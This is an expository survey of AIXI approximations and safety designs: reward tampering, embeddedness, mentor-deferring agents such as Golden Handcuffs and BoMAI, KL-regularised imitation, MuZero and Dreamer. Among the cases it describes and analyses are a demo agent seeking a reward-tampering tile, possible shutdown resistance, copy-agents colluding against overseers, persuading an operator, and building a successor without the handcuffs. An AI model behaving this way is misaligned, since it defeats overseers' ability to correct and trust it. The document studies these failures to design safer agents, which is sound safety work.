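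### What the agent learned, and what came after it

The 2011 journal version of *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* reports results on eight small problems. The agent had to learn each problem's rules from experience.

| Problem | What the agent has to do | Steps of experience | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1d maze | Find the goal in a row of four cells that look alike | 5,000 | 0.50 |
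| Cheese maze | Find the cheese while sensing only adjacent walls | 2,500 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | Listen, then open the door that hides gold and not a tiger | 25,000 | 1.12 |
| Extended tiger | The same, but sit to listen and stand to open | 50,000 | 3.97 |
| 4 × 4 grid | Reach a corner without seeing its own position | 25,000 | 0.24 |
| Noughts and crosses | Beat an opponent who moves at random | 500,000 | 0.60 |
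| Biased rock-paper-scissors | Exploit an opponent who repeats a winning rock | 10,000 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | Play three-card poker against an equilibrium strategy | 5,000,000 | 0.06 |

These scores are at or near the best possible, which in Kuhn poker is 1/18 (about 0.056) per round. The agent matched or beat two earlier general learners, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every problem, though it took up to 12.6 seconds to choose a move. Tree search mattered most in the extended tiger game, where the average score fell from 3.97 to −0.97 with a simpler planner that compared only first actions and chose later actions at random. On most of the other problems, the simpler planner hardly changed the average.

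Pacman was much harder. It had about 10^60 possible states, and the agent could sense only nearby walls, food and ghosts in its line of sight, and faint traces of food. MC-AIXI-CTW learned to avoid walls, look for food and run from ghosts, but not to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill. Its context covered 96 bits, so it predicted from fewer than its last four steps. Veness and colleagues thought it unrealistic to expect this version to handle real images or sound.

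Progress on implementations has been modest since then. In December 2025, *The World Is Bigger!* still cited the 2011 work as its example of a practical approximation. *AIXIjs* (Aslanides, 2017) implemented AIXI-style agents and several variants that run in a web browser, mostly on 10 × 10 grids. *A Model-Free Universal AI* (Kim and Lee, 2026) reported experiments with a computable version of a new agent. Neither AIXI nor MC-AIXI-CTW has a model of itself, and most of the advances have been theoretical work on this flaw.

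### Which safety results carry over

An agent can plan to tamper with its reward only if its model includes that possibility. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) represents Ring and Orseau's delusion box as a function d that turns the reward a judge gives, ř, into the reward the agent observes, r = d(ř). Normally d leaves the reward unchanged, and tampering means reaching a state where it does not. MC-AIXI-CTW, with under four steps of context in Pacman, cannot represent the computer that stores its score, so it cannot plan to reach such a state by altering that computer.

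A weak model protects less than it seems to, because even a simple model can lead an agent into tampering without any concept of tampering. A suffix tree needs only to predict that the maximum reward follows certain recent bits. Suppose the office robot could reach a button that fixed its reward at the maximum. If it pressed the button during one of its random actions, it would learn that pattern as readily as it learns that cleaning brings reward. A weak model does rule out tampering that takes a long sequence of steps, or that the agent could discover only by working out how its computer operates. Everitt and colleagues see no principled reason why an advanced reward maximiser could not find such exploits, since people can see how they would work. The protection therefore weakens as developers improve the model, which they will want to do to make the agent useful.

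Aslanides observed tampering in a running approximation of AIXI. In his demonstration, one tile on a grid dispenses reward, and a blue tile modifies the agent so that everything it perceives afterwards is maximally rewarding. The agent plans six steps ahead. It searches normally for the dispenser until the blue tile is within six steps, then heads straight for the blue tile instead. After the modification, every action earns the maximum reward, so the agent has no incentive to do anything useful.

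Since the agent heads for the blue tile before ever standing on it, its model must already include the tile's effect. The demonstration confirms that a planner will choose tampering when its model contains the option and nobody intervenes, but it does not show an approximation discovering the option itself. Because the change is sudden, an overseer who watched the agent only while the tile was seven or more steps away would have seen an ordinary search for reward.

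Neither Aslanides nor Veness and colleagues report a test with an off-switch, so their experiments do not show whether an AIXI approximation would resist shutdown or accept it. The theory of AIXI and death does not answer this for MC-AIXI-CTW either. It treats any amount by which the total probability falls short of 1 as the chance of dying, but in MC-AIXI-CTW each leaf's probabilities for 0 and 1 add up to exactly 1, so the agent assigns zero probability to its history ending.

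Veness and colleagues add a constant to negative rewards so that the agent receives only non-negative ones, and they treat this as a harmless convenience. If an agent values death at 0, such a shift could change whether it seeks or avoids death, but the shift is harmless for MC-AIXI-CTW. MC-AIXI-CTW could still learn to avoid temporary interruptions if low rewards regularly followed a recognisable warning.

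The problem of dogmatic priors carries over to computable approximations. Aslanides gave an agent a strong but false belief that the squares next to it were traps. A trap would carry a penalty of 5 per step forever, compared with 1 for waiting in the corner. The agent stayed in the corner for the whole run and never found out that there were no traps.

The proof that MC-AIXI-CTW approaches optimal behaviour covers a much narrower range of environments than AIXI's hypotheses do. It requires that the rules stay fixed, that only a limited stretch of recent history matters, and that the agent can always recover from its mistakes. The last condition excludes the accidents that matter most for safety, such as an office robot putting a wet mop in a socket. Veness and colleagues add that the argument is not completely rigorous for the agent they built.

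### Damage to the agent's own computer

Like AIXI, MC-AIXI-CTW uses its actions as context for predicting what it will see, but it never learns to predict the actions themselves. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) mentions a common comparison with a person playing a video game, who watches a screen and presses buttons but does not expect anything in the game to change how they think.

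AIXI's formula assumes that the agent will choose the best available action at every later step. A robot can't safely make that assumption, because its actions can damage the processor that chooses them. Suppose a robot is considering a shortcut that would splash water on its processor and leave it turning in circles, earning no reward. The formula values the shortcut as though an undamaged planner would still choose the later actions. With 100 steps left and a reward of 0.9 available per step, the robot would expect a total of 90 and receive 0.

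Some of AIXI's hypotheses would give the right answer, such as one in which its commands stop having any effect after a splash. But until the first splash, this hypothesis makes the same predictions as one in which the commands keep working, so experience gives AIXI no reason to prefer it. Seeing other machines get wet would help only if AIXI gave weight to the hypothesis that its own commands depend on a similar machine.

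The most direct repair is to predict the agent's actions as well as its percepts (a percept is an observation together with its reward). Wyeth and Hutter analyse a version called joint AIXI, which applies a single universal distribution to the whole sequence of actions and percepts, so the same programs have to account for both. But AIXI's actions are harder to compute than anything its hypotheses can generate, which puts the true history outside the set of hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to guarantee anything about the actions, so they assumed the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

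Wyeth and Hutter study joint AIXI in a very simple environment, where the agent outputs a 0 or a 1 and receives the same digit as its reward. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, joint AIXI's predictor never becomes reliably confident of the next reward. The probability it assigns to the full run of correct rewards falls to 0 as the run gets longer. AIXI's ordinary mixture cannot fail in this way, because one of its hypotheses is that the reward copies the action, and that hypothesis contributes a fixed minimum above 0 to the probability of the correct run.

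Normalising the universal distribution is a small change that gives a much better result. The distribution's probabilities can add up to less than 1, and normalisation rescales them at each step so that they add up to 1. If the predictor gives 0.6 to one outcome and 0.2 to the only alternative, normalisation turns these into 0.75 and 0.25. Wyeth and Hutter prove that, with normalisation, the probability of the correct next percept approaches 1 in every deterministic environment within AIXI's class, whatever actions the adversary chooses. They doubt that the result extends to environments with randomness, though the question is open. The restriction to deterministic environments is serious for a robot with noisy sensors.

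The negative theorem doesn't prove that a deployed joint AIXI would fail, because the agent would choose its own actions and might never produce the sequence that defeats its predictor. That sequence has to be incomputable, but AIXI's policy is incomputable too, so incomputability alone doesn't rule the sequence out. Wyeth and Hutter say they do not know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

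Both theorems are about prediction, and a joint AIXI that predicted perfectly would still maximise the reward it received. It would avoid damaging its own processor, but for the same reason it might guard the processor against an operator trying to turn it off. Solving the embeddedness problem removes one source of accidents but could make an agent harder to correct.

### Agents that predict themselves

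The standard convergence guarantee for Bayesian learning holds when one of the agent's hypotheses is true, a condition called a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet when agents have to predict each other. Suppose two robots share an office. The first needs a hypothesis that matches the second robot's policy. Adding that hypothesis changes the first robot's policy, so the second robot needs a new hypothesis about the first, which changes its policy in turn. The set of hypotheses therefore has to include, from the start, the policies of the agents that use it.

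In 2015, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute used reflective oracles to let AIXI consider environments that are as hard to compute as AIXI itself. A reflective oracle is a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. If AIXI and the environments it considers can all use the oracle, AIXI is no harder to compute than its own hypotheses, and the true history can be among them.

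Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach. One reason is that a program can approximate a suitable oracle in the limit, which gives reflective AIXI an algorithm that someone could stop at any time for a provisional answer. Nobody has shown that AIXI has such an algorithm. But reflective AIXI still assumes unlimited computation, and Wyeth and Hutter say it is not clear how it would treat recursive self-improvement. Goal stability matters most during recursive self-improvement, so for now the approach addresses only prediction.

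Self-AIXI, which Elliot Catt and colleagues introduced in 2023, predicts its own behaviour instead of searching through future plans. *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment* (2025) describes the agent as keeping a weighted mixture of possible policies and giving more weight to those that predict its actions well. The agent uses this mixture to forecast its later actions, then chooses the next action that looks best given the forecast. Catt and colleagues proved that Self-AIXI reaches the same value as AIXI under certain assumptions, and Kim and Lee have since proved a slightly weaker form of optimality without the most restrictive of those assumptions.

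Self-AIXI is indirectly relevant to goal stability. Everitt and colleagues' theorem on goal preservation applies only to an agent that can foresee how modifying itself will change its later behaviour, and Self-AIXI has a mechanism for making such forecasts. If its mixture included the policy of a robot with a wet processor, it could see that the shortcut was a bad idea. However, the convergence results do not show that it would preserve a goal. It values the reward it receives, so a tile like the one in Aslanides's demonstration should attract it too.

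Kim and Lee's own agent, Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), predicts the total discounted reward that will follow each available action, without modelling the environment, and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. It can learn from an action only after observing the total that followed. It counts rewards only up to a fixed horizon, which loses little accuracy. At a discount factor of 0.99, for example, ignoring rewards beyond 459 steps changes the total by at most 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

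Kim and Lee prove that, with suitable settings and a grain of truth, AIQI's expected reward eventually stays within any chosen margin of the best possible. No deterministic policy, including AIXI's, can achieve this for margins below 1/4. The proof relies on AIQI never ceasing to explore. At an exploration rate of 1%, it would pick an action at random about once every 100 steps, regardless of the possible consequences.

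AIQI's results concern prediction and reward, and do not show that its goals would remain stable. The goal-preservation theorem does not cover AIQI, which is model-free. If tampering had led to high total reward in the past, AIQI would predict the same from tampering again.

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (November 2025) goes furthest in treating the agent as part of its world. Its agents form beliefs about whole "universes", each containing the agent, its surroundings and any other agents. In it, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues prove that a suitable predictor exists, the Reflective Universal Inductor, which they offer as an alternative to reflective oracles. Agents that use it can make consistent predictions about each other even though each is predicting the others' predictions.

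Self-prediction also changes how these agents behave. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate. In standard game theory, defection is the rational choice even when the players are identical programs. An embedded agent that recognises its opponent as a copy treats its own choice as evidence of what the copy will choose. It therefore cooperates, because it expects the copy to do the same. The opponent need not be an exact copy. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a preference for simple hypotheses leads an agent to expect some connection between its own policy and its surroundings, since a universe containing similar agents takes fewer bits to describe.

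These results concern prediction and how agents treat each other, and the theory takes each agent's reward as given. The agents cooperate with others that resemble them, which may not include the people overseeing them. For example, two cleaning robots running the same program could use the same reasoning to cover each other's dirt sensors, if that raised both robots' rewards.

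## AIXI variants that defer to a human mentor

The performance guarantee for Kim and Lee's AIQI depends on the agent taking random actions for as long as it runs, which is dangerous wherever some mistakes are permanent. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) proved that the danger is general. Under one assumption about the environment, any agent that is guaranteed to learn the best policy in every computable environment will, with probability 1, eventually be destroyed or incapacitated. They propose leaving exploration to a trusted mentor, and Michael Cohen has co-designed a series of agents that use a mentor in this way.

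### Why an agent cannot explore safely alone

The proof uses a weak standard called asymptotic optimality, which requires the agent's expected future reward to approach the best still achievable from its current situation. An agent trapped in a pit therefore meets the standard if it does as well as it can there.

Suppose the office robot has put a wet mop in a socket nine times and received a shock each time. A program could simulate a world that matches this record but gives the maximum reward forever after the tenth attempt. A robot that never made a tenth attempt would do worse than the best policy in that world, so the guarantee requires it to try again. The same reasoning applies to an eleventh attempt, and to every other finite sequence of actions that the robot keeps having the chance to try. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the robot, its chance of surviving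 is at most 37% for 100 attempts and at most about 0.004% for 1,000.

The assumption is that the environment contains no "heaven", meaning no way to get near-maximal reward forever. An agent that had found heaven could stop looking for anything better. The agent can also escape destruction if it loses every recognisable opportunity to cause it. Cohen and colleagues call this incapacitation, because a real-world agent that cannot destroy itself has lost much of its ability to act.

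Much of reinforcement learning theory avoids the problem by assuming that the agent can recover from every mistake, as the proof for MC-AIXI-CTW does. AIXI instead gives up the guarantee. In one example, action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5, while action 1 either gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, or gives 0 forever. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying action 1 at the first step and returning to action 0 if it fails has an expected value of 0.5875, compared with 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed attempt at step 100, the agent assigns only a 1 in 103 chance to action 1 ever giving a reward. Another attempt then has an expected value of at most about 0.455, so the agent stops exploring. It may miss a permanent reward of 1, but Cohen and colleagues consider its caution reasonable.

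Mentee is an agent that plans like AIXI but leaves exploration to a human mentor. It keeps one set of hypotheses about the environment and another about the mentor's policy. The more it expects to learn from a period of mentoring, the more likely it is to hand over control. Because its initial uncertainty is finite, there is only a finite amount to learn, and the probability of a handover falls to 0. In the limit, Mentee collects at least as much reward as the mentor would, and may collect more.

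Cohen and colleagues built an approximation of Mentee in AIXIjs and tested it on a 10 × 10 grid. Each square had a 20% chance of holding a trap that deducted 30 points per step forever. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Averaged over 20 runs, Mentee scored higher than both its mentor and three agents that explored for themselves until they fell into traps. It deferred to the mentor in about 6.7% of steps. This is direct evidence that a weak mentor can be enough, though no human mentor would know the traps perfectly, as this one did.

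Mentee's guarantee covers only its exploration. When it acts on its own, it maximises expected reward, and it may enter a trap that it has wrongly judged safe. The design also would not stop it from tampering with its reward.

### Golden Handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) extends the caution to the actions that the agent chooses itself. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's prior also includes environments where rewards can be as low as −L, where L is a large number that the designers choose. After long experience of good rewards, the agent becomes confident that familiar behaviour will keep producing them, but it cannot be equally confident about anything new. Because its rewards are already high, it could gain little by trying something new and, as far as it knows, could lose a great deal.

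In a one-step example with made-up numbers, a familiar cleaning plan gives a certain reward of 0.9. A novel plan gives a reward of 1.0, except that with probability p it produces the worst reward the agent believes possible. If that worst reward is 0, the novel plan's expected reward is 1 − p, and the agent prefers it whenever p is below 10%. If the worst reward is −100 (L = 100), the expected reward is (1 − p) − 100p, or 1 − 101p, and the agent prefers the novel plan only if p is below 0.1/101, just under 0.1%. At L = 1,000,000, the limit is about one in ten million.

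Designers could get the same result without negative numbers by scaling the real rewards into the top of the range. If the agent believes rewards can go as low as 0, real rewards between about 0.99 and 1 correspond to L = 100.

The agent hands control to a mentor in two cases. Before each step, it calculates the expected value of its best plan, on a scale where a constant reward of 0.9 forever is worth 0.9. If the value is −1 or lower, a mentor chooses the action. With L = 100, this happens if even a plan that otherwise earns the maximum reward has about a 2% chance of leading to a reward of −100 forever. The agent also hands over control at random, in order to explore. At step t, with probability t^(−1/3), it picks one of its mentors at random and lets that mentor act for ln(t)/(6(1 − γ)) steps. These random handovers become rarer over time but last longer, so that the agent can see what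 a mentor's strategy leads to.

Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent learns to do about as well as its best mentor, leaving aside any mentor it hardly ever consults. For any fixed margin and any ε above 0, the number of steps among the first T at which the agent falls short by more than that margin grows more slowly than T^(2/3 + ε), so the share of such steps goes to zero. They also prove that the first trigger fires only a limited number of times. For L = 100, γ = 0.99 and a true environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, the expected number is at most about 6.9 million over the agent's whole life.

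The random handovers become less frequent only slowly. With γ = 0.99, at the millionth step a handover has a 1% chance of starting and lasts about 230 steps, so mentors would still choose roughly 70% of the actions. At the billionth step they would choose about a quarter. This schedule would suit an automated mentor better than a human one.

The safety theorem concerns any event E that a program can recognise from the agent's history and its latest action. K(E) is the length in bits of the shortest program that does so. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that if

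L ≥ 2^(K(E) + C),

where C is a constant that is the same for every event, then the optimising policy never causes E for the first time. Either a mentor causes it first or no action of the agent's ever does.

The proof relies on the breadth of AIXI's prior. For any simple event that has not yet happened, the prior includes a hypothesis that the world works exactly as experience suggests until the event occurs, after which the agent receives a reward of −L forever. This hypothesis has predicted everything so far as well as the ordinary one, so no evidence counts against it. It has a lower weight only because describing the event takes extra bits. Each extra bit halves the weight, and doubling L offsets this.

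Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior also used the threat of permanent punishment, but to hold an agent to a single lazy policy. Golden Handcuffs attaches the threat to every simple unprecedented event and lets the agent consult a mentor, so the agent can still adopt a better strategy once a mentor has shown that it is safe. The design also counters the argument that a reward maximiser should try tampering once to see what happens. If no mentor has ever tampered and L is large enough for a program that recognises tampering, the agent will judge the first attempt too dangerous to make.

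However, a larger L weakens the performance guarantee. Ebtekar and Cohen's bound on the sum of squared shortfalls includes the term 6(L + 1)²T^(2/3). Each squared shortfall is at most 1, so the sum can never exceed T, and the bound is uninformative until T exceeds that term. For L = 100, this takes about 2 × 10^14 steps. For an event that takes 30 bits to recognise, L would have to be at least a billion even if C were 0, and the bound would be uninformative for roughly the first 10^56 steps. The agent may learn much faster than the worst-case bound implies, but the two theorems together do not guarantee that it is both safe and useful within any realistic lifetime.

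### Earlier designs: pessimism and a sealed room

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes the closest ancestor of Golden Handcuffs. The agent keeps its hypotheses about the world in order of probability until their total weight passes a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across those hypotheses. Suppose the office robot has three hypotheses with weights of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. At β = 0.95, it keeps the first two. If a novel plan yields a reward of 1.0 under the first and 0 under the second, the robot will prefer a familiar plan that yields 0.9 under both, because the novel plan's worst case is 0. The robot ignores the third hypothesis, even if that hypothesis predicts that the plan will set fire to the building.

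To decide whether to ask its mentor, the agent draws one hypothesis about the world and one about the mentor at random, in proportion to their weights, and uses them to estimate how much reward the mentor would earn. It asks if this estimate exceeds the agent's worst-case value by a random margin, or if that worst-case value is 0. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor and that the probability of asking goes to 0, but they give no rate for either.

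Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem has the same form as Ebtekar and Cohen's later one, except that it holds only with high probability. The chance that the agent is ever the first to cause an event E is at most (1 − β)/w, where w is the prior weight of the hypothesis that the world is normal until E happens and gives no reward afterwards. If w is one in a million, guaranteeing a chance of at most 1% requires β to be at least 0.99999999. The weight w also shrinks as the true environment gets more complex. Ebtekar and Cohen's bound does not depend on that complexity, which they consider an improvement. Cohen and Hutter point out that letting the mentor act for a long time first could considerably raise the weight on the true environment.

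A pessimistic agent can do better than imitate its mentor. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, heads gives a reward of 1 and tails gives 0.5, and the mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin. The agent ends up choosing heads more than half the time, however high the pessimism parameter β is. Because the mentor has taken both actions, the agent can favour the better one.

A mentor needs to understand less to set precedents than to approve each action. A cleaner who would never mix two chemicals may not know that the mixture is poisonous, and so might approve it if a robot suggested it. Under either theorem, the cleaner only has to avoid mixing them, if the event is simple enough for the agent's settings to cover. Cohen's objection that a capable agent could fool a reviewer with innocent-looking steps is therefore weaker here.

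*Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2019) tries to limit what the agent can gain instead of what it will risk. Its boxed myopic agent, BoMAI, runs on a computer in a sealed room, where it exchanges text with a human operator. The agent maximises only the reward for the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens and every remaining reward is 0. The agent's rewards for the episode are therefore final before its actions can affect anything outside, so power over the outside world is no use to it. A separate human mentor takes over for whole episodes when the agent expects to learn enough from them.

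The rewards are final only in the sense that a computer has stored them. BoMAI might hypothesise that its reward is the number the memory eventually holds, and it might persuade the operator to do something after leaving the room that changes it. Past experience can't rule out this hypothesis, just as it couldn't for AIXI and the dirt sensor. Cohen and colleagues therefore make BoMAI give less weight to hypotheses that use more memory to predict an episode's events. A model of the room and the outside world should need more memory than a model of the room alone, so a strong enough penalty should favour the harmless hypothesis.

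Cohen and colleagues prove that, as the penalty becomes more severe, the probability that BoMAI eventually settles on harmless models for good approaches 1. The theorem assumes that accurate but harmful models need more memory than harmless ones. To support this assumption, they looked at the better-performing agents on a public leaderboard for OpenAI Gym and found that memory use increased with the size of the environment. They offer this only as a proof of concept, and it is weak evidence about models of a room and the world around it. The theorem also gives no protection in the early episodes.

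BoMAI also has an incentive to give answers that convince the operator, whether or not they are correct. Cohen and colleagues think people can find and fix this failure by trial and error, because the agent gains nothing from causing harm outside the room. An operator who believed a wrong answer could still do harm by acting on it. The design also can't be used for an office robot, which has to work outside a sealed room.

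### Staying close to a demonstrated policy

Instead of calling on a mentor as needed, designers can record a trusted person's behaviour, train a model to imitate it, and penalise the agent for departing from the imitation. The agent then maximises

expected reward − λ · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where π is the agent's policy, π_ref is the imitation and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The KL divergence measures how much evidence the agent's actions would give, on average, that the agent chose them and the imitation did not. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) treats this as the standard objective for training language models both on human preferences and on answers that a program can check, though practical algorithms only approximate it.

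The penalty can keep the agent from exploiting errors in its reward, but *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) argues that it does not mitigate heavy-tailed errors, which are occasionally enormous. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies another weakness, in the imitation itself. In an unfamiliar situation, a careful imitator can't predict with certainty what the person would do, so it has to assign some probability to actions the person would never take.

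Suppose a trusted cleaner would never tape over the dirt sensor, but the imitator gives taping a probability of 1 in 1,000 in an office unlike any it has seen. An agent that always tapes over the sensor there receives a one-time penalty of ln 1,000, or about 6.9 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms). Its divergence from the cleaner's real policy is infinite, because the cleaner would never do this. Safety requires the imitator to rule out actions the cleaner would never take, but training only ensures that it rarely rules out actions the cleaner does take.

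Cohen and colleagues prove a general result about an ideal Bayesian imitator. After any simple unprecedented event, some policy achieves near-maximal expected reward while staying close to the imitator. The policy's total divergence from the imitator is limited roughly by the combined length of the shortest programs that describe the event, the reward function and a number that sets the reward target. This limit doesn't depend on how much data the imitator has seen. More data leaves fewer simple events unprecedented, but the complexity of the simplest event that has not yet occurred grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

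They also ran an experiment with Mixtral, an openly available language model. The trained agent played a teacher and Mixtral played the student, and the agent received more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Mixtral also served as the imitation that the agent had to stay close to, with a total budget of 10 or 20 nats per conversation. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and gave a reward of 0.5, and although the first few silences used part of the budget, further silence used almost none. In comparisons of transcripts, GPT-3.5 preferred the untrained model's teaching 88.7% of the time.

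With a budget of 10 nats, the teacher also fell silent, but less reliably. That budget still allows behaviour that the imitator would produce about once in 22,000 conversations, and Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers fall silent like this even that often. They acknowledge that the experiment does not test the theory's claim that near-optimal policies are simple because they are near-optimal. It does support the rest of the mechanism, since a modest budget was enough to make a good predictor adopt simple behaviour that its training data would hardly ever contain.

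Cohen and colleagues propose a pessimistic imitator as a fix. It keeps its leading hypotheses about the demonstrator and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it. If one leading hypothesis is that the cleaner would never tape over the sensor, taping gets probability 0, and no finite budget allows it. The probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the agent asks for help with probability equal to the shortfall. If the truth is among the leading hypotheses, the agent is at least as close to the real demonstrator as it is to this imitator. Cohen and colleagues could not test the fix because nobody had a practical way to approximate such an imitator. Golden Handcuffs gives its agent more freedom. The agent maximises expected reward whenever no mentor is in control, and it can combine familiar actions in ways that no demonstrator would.

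### What the guarantees depend on

Golden Handcuffs is safe only if its mentors are safe, and even a mentor who does nothing wrong can set a bad precedent. If the cleaner covers the dirt sensor once to wipe it, the event "the sensor is covered" is no longer unprecedented, so the theorem for first occurrences no longer guarantees that the robot won't cover it. Designers can leave a margin by choosing a larger L. If L is 1,000 times the value needed for a first occurrence, Ebtekar and Cohen's formula implies that the optimising policy cannot cause any of the first 36 occurrences. After that, protection depends on a more specific event, such as covering the sensor while the floor is dirty, which takes more bits to describe.

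Mentors also have to act safely in situations they did not create. An experienced cleaner may never spill water from a ladder because she never carries a full bucket up one, but she could have to take over from a robot that is already at the top with a full bucket. Ebtekar and Cohen recognise that each mentor inherits the effects of the other policies' earlier actions, and they leave open how far a mentor can stay safe in those situations.

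The restriction to simple events is harder to assess. An event that is short to describe in English, such as "someone gets hurt", may need a very long program to recognise it from camera images and motor commands. Program length and the constant C also depend on the universal machine that defines the prior, so it is hard to know which catastrophes a given L would cover. Raising L as a precaution makes the agent more reluctant to do anything new, including things that people would welcome. The theorem applies to good and bad novelty alike, so an agent whose mentors cannot cure a disease may be unable to cure it either.

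An exact Golden Handcuffs agent is incomputable, as AIXI is. Cohen and Hutter's version can use a restricted set of hypotheses that covers only events a program can recognise quickly, but it remains impractical unless the set is very simple. Ebtekar and Cohen suggest that neural networks may approximate AIXI's kind of prediction well enough to carry the idea over, but they report no experiments. They say experiments will have to show whether any setting of L gives both acceptable safety and performance on real tasks. The Mixtral result is a reason for caution about such approximations, because the safeguard in that case failed through the same uncertainty about novel situations that Golden Handcuffs relies on for protection.

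The design has one advantage over an off-switch for correcting the agent. An operator has to notice a problem before pressing the switch, whereas this agent hands over control based on its own estimate of its prospects, and the mentor who takes over can shut it down. But the design shares a weakness with agents that plan as if nobody could press their off-switch. Ebtekar and Cohen warn that the agent might build a successor without the handcuffs, which a mentor may be unable to stop. Building one might count as an unprecedented event, and the theorem would then rule it out if L were large enough. However, an agent that works at a computer probably has mentors who write and start programs every day, and a program that recognises only the dangerous ones could be very long.

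## MuZero and Dreamer: agents that plan with a learned model

MuZero and Dreamer are working systems, so we can look for their goals in particular networks and training steps. Both learn a world model from experience. MuZero searches its model before every move, while Dreamer uses its model to train a policy and then acts without searching. Some safety arguments about planners therefore apply to MuZero whenever it acts, but to Dreamer only while it trains.

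### How MuZero searches

DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi by searching ahead with the real rules of each game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, an agent that doesn't need the rules because it learns three functions instead. The representation function turns recent observations, such as the screen of a video game, into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state. The prediction function takes a hidden state and estimates its value (how much reward will follow) and which actions are worth trying.

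MuZero chooses a move by searching a tree of possible futures, much as MC-AIXI-CTW does. When a simulation reaches a new situation, MuZero uses its learned estimate of that situation's value instead of playing random moves to a horizon, as MC-AIXI-CTW would. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in an Atari game, MuZero picks an action with probability proportional to how often the search tried it.

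MuZero trains on stored games. It runs its model forward five steps from a recorded position and adjusts all three functions together. The predicted rewards should match the recorded ones, the suggested actions should match those the search selected, and the values should match the final result or, in Atari, the rewards of the next several steps plus a later search estimate. The hidden state does not need to describe the board or the screen, so the agent can use any internal rules that make these predictions accurate.

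MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was about 20 times that of human testers, and it beat the best earlier model-free agent in 42 of them. In Go, searching with the learned model worked as well as searching with the real rules for up to ten seconds a move, although MuZero had trained with searches of about a tenth of a second. In Atari, extra search helped only slightly, and the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the Atari model may be less accurate. MuZero also played Atari well with a single simulation, which amounts to following the policy network without planning.

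### How Dreamer trains

Dreamer's third version, DreamerV3, appeared in *Nature* in 2025. An earlier version of the paper, *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2023), reported that DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods on more than 150 tasks with a single configuration. *Encoding Memory in World Models with Test-Time Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the agent's three parts. A world model compresses each observation into a compact state and predicts the next state from the current one and an action. A critic estimates the value of states, and an actor (Dreamer's policy) selects actions.

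The world model learns from real experience, while the actor and critic learn from sequences that the world model imagines. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the target for each imagined step:

V_t^λ = r̂_t + γ((1 − λ)·V(z_{t+1}) + λ·V_{t+1}^λ)

Here r̂_t is the predicted reward, V(z_{t+1}) is the critic's estimate for the next imagined state, and γ is the discount factor. λ sets how much the target relies on the critic. At λ = 0, the target is one predicted reward plus the critic's estimate of everything after it. At λ = 1, it adds up all the predicted rewards in the imagined sequence and uses the critic only at the end. The actor learns to choose actions that lead to high values of this target. The formula contains no real rewards, so the designers' reward function affects the actor only through what the reward predictor has learned from it.

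The newest main version, Dreamer 4, learns without acting in the real environment. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play in Minecraft, a video game about gathering materials and building things. Dreamer 4 first learns to predict the video, then to imitate the players and predict the rewards for 20 tasks, such as obtaining particular items. Finally, it improves its policy by reinforcement learning on imagined play.

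In 1,000 one-hour test episodes, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, compared with 11% for an imitation-only agent built on the Gemma 3 vision-language model. It found diamonds in 0.7% of episodes and was the first agent to find any after learning only from recordings. An experienced player needs about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to find one. Danijar Hafner, who invented Dreamer, now runs Embo, a company building general-purpose robots. Training on recordings suits robots because a half-trained robot can do damage.

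### Where the goal sits

In both designs, four parts can carry something like a goal.

| Part | In MuZero | In Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward function | Game score or result | Events in the recordings that mark a task as done |
| Reward predictor | Learned from recorded rewards | Learned from the recordings, then fixed during imagined practice |
| Value function | Learned from recorded rewards and later searches | Learned from predicted rewards |
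| Policy | Learned from search results, then improved by search at each move | Learned from imagined play, with a penalty for departing from imitation |

Correcting the reward function changes the rest of the agent only gradually. If the designers of a MuZero-style office robot penalise its habit of sweeping dirt into the corridor, the reward predictor will still predict the old rewards, and training on stored experience will reinforce those predictions unless somebody deletes or relabels the data. The value function and policy change only as they are trained on new experience and new search results. Since MuZero can play well from its policy network alone, switching off the search would not remove the old habit either.

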